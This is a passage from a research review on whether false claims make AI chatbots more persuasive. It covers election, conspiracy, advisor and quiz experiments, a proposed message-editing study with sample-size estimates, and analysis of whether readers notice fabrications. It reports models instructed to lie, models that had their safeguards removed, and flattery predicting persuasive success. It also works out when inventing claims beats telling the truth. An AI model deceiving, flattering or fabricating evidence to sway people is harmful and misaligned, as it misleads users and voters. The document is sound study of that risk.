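None of these accuracy gaps came with a clear difference in persuasion, but the estimates are imprecise. In Poland, where the two effects were almost identical, the true difference could be about 3.4 points in favor of either chatbot.

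The American accuracy gap seems to extend beyond one model. Lin and colleagues asked 12 other models to write opening replies to a sample of the participants, and the replies in favour of Trump scored almost 49 points lower on average. They also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the fact-checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict.

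Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* concludes that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". The comparison between candidates can't support this, because the researchers assigned people to a candidate's chatbot, not to true or false claims about the same candidate. Suppose the model could find fewer good true arguments for Trump than for Harris and compensated with false claims. The two chatbots could then be equally persuasive, but a chatbot for Trump that made only true claims would be less persuasive. The results would look the same if the false claims had no effect and the true ones were equally strong on both sides.

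### Shorter conversations with fewer claims

Another version of the *Just the Facts* experiment included an instruction to the model to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". Conversations shrank from an average of 1,226 words to 588, and claims fell from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline version. After adjustment, the shorter version was 2.69 points more effective, with an interval from 1.49 points less effective to 6.90 points more effective.

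This is a problem for the view that every extra claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion. The Levers study found a slope of 0.30 points per claim, so losing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval. But the studies count claims differently, and many of the claims in *Just the Facts* were too general or too marginal to help the argument. If only specific factual claims are counted, about 4.6 were lost per conversation, and the predicted reduction is 1.4 points, which is just inside the interval.

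Extra claims may also add less persuasion when a message already contains many. The shorter conversations still had nearly 18 claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited models to human speed and length, the number fell much further, to about 12, and the models became clearly less persuasive.

The model also shortened selectively, keeping most of its factual rebuttal and presumably its strongest arguments while cutting much more of its attempts to build rapport. A fact-checker has to delete the false claims however persuasive they are. This may reduce persuasiveness as little as the shortening did if those claims are mostly padding, but it could do so much more if they include the most striking figure in the message.

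### An experiment with five versions of each message

An experiment that edited finished messages could directly test whether false claims make them more persuasive. Researchers would start with several dozen model-written messages on ordinary policy issues, each containing about ten checkable claims. Human fact-checkers would confirm that about four of the ten were false. Editors would then prepare five versions of each message, and each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

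Fixed messages are somewhat less persuasive than conversations. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, one message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the static messages had about 71% and 66% of the effect. The advantage of fixed messages is that an edit can't change what the participant asks or how the model answers.

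The table shows how much persuasion the claims in each version would add, assuming that each true claim adds 0.30 percentage points and that the claims' effects add up.

| Version | True claims | False claims | If false claims add nothing | If they add 0.30 pp each | If they add 0.60 pp each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 1.8 pp | 3.0 pp | 4.2 pp |
| False claims deleted | 6 | 0 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp |
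| False claims deleted, then refilled to the original length | 6 | 0 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp |
| False claims replaced by true ones | 10 | 0 | 3.0 pp | 3.0 pp | 3.0 pp |
| Four true claims deleted | 2 | 4 | 0.6 pp | 1.8 pp | 3.0 pp |

The deletion effect is the difference in persuasiveness between the original message and the version without its false claims. The main danger is that deleting a claim can leave other sentences that no longer make sense. Editors can repair these sentences, but they should record every extra change so that the researchers can repeat the analysis using only messages that needed no repairs.

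Deletion also shortens the message, and readers may take length as a sign of a strong case. The refilled version restores the length with sentences that make no checkable claims, such as a restatement of the main point. If it persuades readers more than the version with deletions alone, length or the added text has some effect of its own. Repetition might strengthen the argument or bore the reader, so the researchers should test several kinds of filler.

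The researchers would compare the original message with the version in which true claims replace the false ones to find out whether an honest message could persuade just as well. The difference in persuasiveness is the replacement effect. Editors won't always find a true claim that is equally striking, or any suitable one at all. The researchers should report how often this happens and keep those messages in the other comparisons.

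The version with four true claims deleted shows how much true claims contribute to persuasion and how much any cut weakens a message. If deleting four true claims reduces persuasion as much as deleting four false ones, the false claims were no more persuasive than the true ones. This comparison works only if the two sets of deleted claims are otherwise similar, including in their position, precision and how many other sentences depend on them. If an editor cuts the central statistic from one version and a passing remark from the other, the difference in persuasion reflects the claims' importance rather than their truth.

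In the simple model, the difference between the replaced version and the original should equal the difference between the version without false claims and the version without four true claims. In the table, both differences are 1.2 pp if false claims add nothing, zero if they are as persuasive as true ones, and −1.2 pp if they are twice as persuasive. If the two differences are not equal in a real experiment, the replacements may have been weaker than the original true claims, some edits may have damaged the argument, or the claims' effects may not simply add together.

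Editing can also change a message's tone. A language model asked to delete one sentence may smooth out the rest, so the model should also edit the original, with instructions to leave every claim alone. Raters who don't know which version they are reading can then check whether the two sound equally confident and fluent. *Just the Facts* suggests that tone does not have a very large effect. When the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, it made much less effort to build rapport, but belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the baseline version. However, the interval for the difference extends about 4 points in the unfavourable direction, so a change in tone could still hide or imitate a 1-point effect.

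### How many people it would take

The Levers comparison between a model told to fabricate and the same model under the information prompt can be used to estimate the sample size needed. With about 3,600 people, its standard error was 0.51 pp. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 1.4 pp. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

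| Difference to detect | People needed for two versions | People needed for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | about 1,800 | about 4,600 |
| 1 pp | about 7,400 | about 18,500 |
| 0.5 pp | about 29,000 | about 73,000 |

A five-version experiment that could detect an effect of 1 pp would need fewer than half as many participants as the Levers study. If false claims are as persuasive as true ones, the deletion effect in the example is 1.2 pp, so that sample would be enough. If each false claim adds only 0.12 pp, the deletion effect is about 0.5 pp, and the experiment would need the larger sample.

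A result of zero would also be informative. With 7,400 people in two versions, the margin of error is about 0.7 pp. If replacing four false claims with true ones had no measured effect, the researchers could conclude that a false claim is at most about 0.17 pp more or less persuasive than a true one. With 3,600 people, the same result would allow a difference of up to about 0.25 pp per claim, which is nearly as large as the Levers slope for a whole claim.

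The experiment can gain precision without recruiting more people. If each participant reads messages on three unrelated issues, it might need only a third as many participants, provided that one person's answers on different issues vary independently. But someone who notices a suspicious figure in the first message may distrust the next two, so the analysts should also check the results for the first message alone. Choosing messages with eight false claims instead of four would double the expected difference and cut the required sample to a quarter. But such messages are less typical, and a reader may become suspicious of eight false claims but not of four.

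Comparing versions of a message doesn't require a control group, but adding one would show how large the deletion effect is relative to the message's total persuasive effect. A loss of 1 percentage point is a third of the total effect if the original message persuades by 3 points, but only a tenth if it persuades by 10.

### Correcting the claims afterwards

In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, after an unconstrained model had argued for a participant's conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, belief then fell by 17.7 points in the experiment with the model whose safeguards had been removed, and by 14.6 points in the one with the standard model. This left belief 5.83 and 3.20 points, respectively, below where it had started.

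Cancelling the false claims alone should not have pushed belief below its starting level. The first conversation had raised belief by 13.7 points in one experiment and 11.9 in the other, and whatever the true claims and the rest of the conversation had added should remain. Belief could fall below its starting level only if the rest of the conversation had made people doubt the theory, which is unlikely because the model was arguing for it.

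The difference is even larger if false claims caused only part of the original increase. About 26.5% of the claims from the model without safeguards were false. If all claims had been equally persuasive and nothing else had affected belief, the false ones would have contributed about 3.6 points. The correction reduced belief by 17.7 points, nearly five times as much, so using that reduction to measure how much the false claims had persuaded people would greatly overestimate their effect.

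The procedure explains much of the excess. Participants first saw a screen warning them that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions to show they understood. They then chatted with a model that had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first model's instructions. It was told to identify each false claim, correct it in as much detail as possible, and provide "critical thinking tools".

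The correction also serves as a new argument against the theory. A participant who had heard an invented confession about the moon landings might learn both that the confession never happened and why thousands of people couldn't have kept such a secret. In the first experiment, people who heard only arguments against their theory lowered their belief by 12.1 points. The group that received the correction ended 5.83 points below its starting level, which is about what one would expect if the correction had cancelled the effect of the first conversation and then worked about half as well as an ordinary debunking.

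The warning may also have made people doubt true claims. The second model could also add missing context to true but misleading statements, which would reduce belief without correcting anything false. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had just read on the screen that the AI had misled them.

The third experiment supports the view that correction does more than remove false claims. The truth-constrained model made only about 0.7 false claims per conversation, so a rebuttal that affected only false claims would have had few to counter. Belief still fell substantially after the correction.

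The experiments can't show how much each of these influences contributed, because everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received the whole correction. To measure how much of a correction's effect depends on having read the false claims, researchers could randomly assign people to read either an original message or a version without its false claims, then give half of each group the same correction. If the correction only cancelled the effect of the false claims, it would lower attitude scores only among readers of the original. If it lowered scores by 6 points among those readers and 4 points among the others, the 2-point difference would come from having read the false claims.

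One weakness of this design is that a correction introduces the false claims to readers who never saw them, and they may find it odd to read a rebuttal of something the message didn't contain. The researchers could describe the claims to everyone, in the same words, as ones that "some chatbots have made". They would also need more people, because the result is a difference between two differences. Detecting a 1 percentage point effect would take about 29,000 people across the four groups.

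A correction can also change beliefs about particular facts without reversing every attitude the original message affected. In the first conspiracy experiment, arguments for one theory also made people more inclined to believe theories they hadn't discussed, and raised their trust in generative AI by 0.51 on a 1-to-7 scale. Both effects were measured before the correction. Afterwards, participants rated only the theory they had discussed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the changes in their wider beliefs or trust in AI lasted.

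Conditions also favoured the correction, which came minutes after the false claims and went to participants who had started out unsure about the theory. *Just the Facts* cites earlier reviews in which corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation usually had modest effects, which often shrank or disappeared among committed believers. Outside an experiment, a correction may arrive weeks later, if at all. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month without any correction. A study of lasting influence would therefore have to compare people who received a correction with people who didn't, and measure both groups' attitudes again weeks later. Otherwise, researchers could mistake ordinary fading for a successful correction.

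## Whether readers notice false claims, and why these might persuade

A false claim can be less persuasive than a true one that reads the same only if the reader has some sign that it is false. The claim may contradict something the reader knows or another part of the message, or the reader may look it up. Otherwise, someone who reads, incorrectly, that a heat pump saves the average household £900 a year has no reason to respond differently than if the figure were correct. In conversations about policy, people seem to notice almost none of the false claims. They resist wrong answers better when a question has a definite answer and they are already confident of it.

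### What people noticed in conversations about policy

In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people after the conversation whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were false was only 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in suspicion.

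Errors in both measures make the correlation look smaller than it is, because the fact-checking model mislabels some claims and a single rating measures suspicion only roughly. But even if only 70% of the variation in measured accuracy and 50% of the variation in ratings were real, the corrected correlation would be 0.05 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.08, which is still very weak.

False claims were also associated as strongly as true ones with people's sense that they had learned a lot. People seem to feel they have learned more when a conversation contains more factual material. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, ratings for learning and for strength of argument each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by six or seven. Readers therefore seem to treat false claims like any other information. This fits the regression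 in the Levers study, which found no extra persuasion from false claims after controlling for the total number of claims.

### Advisors that argue for wrong answers

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used questions with definite answers, which gives people a better chance of catching an error. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (the level falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered each of those again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

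Over the first four conversations, the researchers varied how often the advisor argued for the right answer. Participants who received feedback saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Last question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
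|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant right and confident | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant right and confident | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated how often the advisor said incorrect things at 4.0 out of 7 if it had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and 3.0 if it had always been right. But they did not follow the wrong advisor measurably less often, so people who suspect that a source makes mistakes may still believe its next claim.

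The researchers also tested whether a model persuades better when it argues for the right answer. They combined the first and last conversations, in which the advisor's record couldn't distort the comparison. People who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. Arguing for the right answer made the model only about 1 percentage point more successful with people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points more successful with people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confident in a right answer and so were hard to talk out of it.

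That analysis was exploratory. In a preregistered test using answers that people held confidently, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisors succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, so they had more trouble than the model defending a wrong answer.

Discussion also seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer but no reasons. Without feedback, they switched to the right answer 25% of the time and to the wrong one 32% of the time. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Perhaps people catch errors in the reasoning a model offers, which they can't do when they see only an answer.

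### Flattery, falsehoods and success

The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the conversations for 14 features, such as flattery, mathematical arguments and false statements. Tested separately, flattery and misleading statements were associated with more success, while appeals to authority and acknowledging the other person's view were associated with less. When the researchers tested features together, only flattery and misleading statements still predicted success. In a separate analysis of the advisor's first message, adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, flattery was the only predictor, and the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when it was present.

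None of these analyses found that false statements predicted success, but they were unlikely to detect a link even if one existed. Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer and 7% when arguing for a right one, so adjusting for whether the answer was right left little variation in false statements to analyse. The result for misleading statements is also tentative, because human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

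### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with money at stake. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

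Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The share of correct answers gives a fairer comparison.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer |
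|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

In the first experiment, people working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of getting a question right. Claude doubled these odds, to 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the right answer, and halved them, to 1.2 to 1, when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek had a larger effect when it argued for wrong answers. These figures are no evidence that the truth is easier to argue for, but the comparison is rough, because the 88.6% and the 82.4% should have matched, and using the higher figure would give right answers an advantage.

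Quiz takers became harder to mislead. With each question, the share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who followed it to a right one hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after such an experience. People who know more are more likely to catch an error and are also harder to persuade, which alone could explain this drop. If that were the explanation, compliance with human persuaders should have fallen similarly, but it barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

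False claims may be hard to spot partly because models don't sound less sure when they make them. In a mediation analysis, confident words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage over human persuaders. However, DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that confident wording explained the advantage of the models they tested.

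### Why a false answer is not a false claim

The quiz and advisor experiments don't isolate the effect of false claims, because a persuader can defend a wrong answer with true statements. Someone arguing that the water level rises when the rock goes into the pool could truthfully say that a submerged rock displaces water, but leave out that the rock displaced even more water while the canoe was carrying it. A persuader can also support a right answer with false statements. On a question about whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother, GPT-5 argued for the right answer but repeatedly misstated the height of Mount Everest, once making it about four times too tall.

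Wrong answers are also harder for a model to defend. In the advisor experiments, models used less mathematics when arguing for wrong answers. They also gave up their position in 8.0% of those conversations, compared with 1 of the 1,467 in which they argued for the right answer. Right answers could therefore be more persuasive even if nobody noticed a false claim. If right answers were no more persuasive, false claims might have compensated for the weaker case. To isolate the effect of false claims, researchers would have to keep the answer the same and change only the claims that support it.

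### What a persuader gains from being free to invent

When two persuaders argue for the same policy, one that is free to make things up can use every argument available to one confined to true claims, as well as any it invents. Its best possible message is therefore at least as persuasive as the best message containing only true claims. An ideal persuader can't lose by having this freedom, as long as readers don't suspect that it might be making things up, because it can still tell the truth when that works best. Costello and colleagues suggest a version of this argument when they write that models promoting false beliefs are "unconstrained by the truth".

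The argument doesn't determine the size of the gain, which depends mainly on how good the true arguments already are. Suppose the strength of possible arguments follows a normal distribution, and true and invented arguments are equally strong on average. Adding 100 invented arguments to 100 true ones strengthens the best available argument by only about 0.24 standard deviations. If there were only 5 true arguments, the same 100 invented arguments would add about 1.4 standard deviations. Inventing arguments should therefore help someone defending net zero much less than someone claiming that the moon landings were faked.

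Invented evidence may also be better than average, because a persuader can make it fit the argument exactly and tell readers something they have never heard. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues offer some support for this. In the first experiment, people rated how much new information the model gave them at 6.15 out of 10 when it argued for the conspiracy and 5.14 when it argued against, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The differences were similar with the standard version of GPT-4o, at 0.38 for new information and 0.28 for argument strength.

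But these ratings compare arguments for and against a theory, not true and false claims. Participants had chosen theories they already found somewhat credible, so they may have welcomed arguments in favour. They also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory. Evidence for a fringe theory may be unfamiliar to most people even when it is true. In the third experiment, with the truth constraint, the model still received slightly higher ratings for new information when it argued for conspiracies, which suggests that false claims weren't the only reason for the difference.

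In an analysis of all four experiments, the difference in ratings between the two sides did not vary reliably with how false the claims were (p = 0.12). The paper is inconsistent about which side people rated higher in that analysis, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Where the argument breaks down

Real models aren't ideal persuaders, so a model that may invent evidence can replace a good true argument with a poor invention, or tell a story that doesn't hold together. One question in the advisor experiments asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day 10 size. The right answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Participants could work through the simple arithmetic themselves, but an invented statistic about household energy bills is much harder to check.

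The argument also depends on readers not suspecting the persuader. Suspicion is common, but it removes the advantage of making things up only if readers direct it at the dishonest persuader or the false claims. If people assume that any chatbot makes some things up, they will discount an honest model too, and the dishonest one may still be more persuasive. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and the advisor experiments included a similar warning. These warnings applied equally to right and wrong advice, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

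People may also be more cautious in public than in private. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, even though belief rose by more than 20 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Some people may have held back because they doubted what they had just read, but fear of embarrassment would have the same effect whether the claims were true or false.

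### When readers can check, or have time to think

These quiz and advisor experiments mostly measure what people notice unaided. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* excluded anyone who admitted consulting outside sources. It also gave some participants feedback, which made reliable checking immediate and effortless. When participants were right and confident, an advisor that had always been wrong misled them 48% of the time without feedback and 21% with it.

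Checking gives the persuader something to lose. Suppose that a true claim adds 0.30 pp and an invented one adds 0.40 pp if the reader doesn't catch it. A reader who does catch it trusts the rest of the message less, which costs the persuader 0.90 pp. If a share c of readers catch the invention, its average value is:

0.40 × (1 − c) − 0.90 × c

This is greater than 0.30 only if c is below about 8%. A small chance of exposure can therefore make a true claim the better choice, if a good one is available. If the best true claim adds nothing, inventing one helps as long as fewer than about 31% of readers catch it.

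Readers may also have too little time to question false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models sent about 294 words almost instantly, whereas elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. The researchers suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation is right, the models' influence should have faded faster than that of the debaters and other human persuaders. A follow-up survey five to ten months later found no sign of this. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, so the models had kept at least as large a share. But the survey measured the effect of whole conversations, and the effect of false claims could fade differently from that of true ones.

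For more time to help readers, it would also have to lead them to think more. In the advisor experiments, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking were modestly harder to persuade. The model's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower among people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale measuring this enjoyment.
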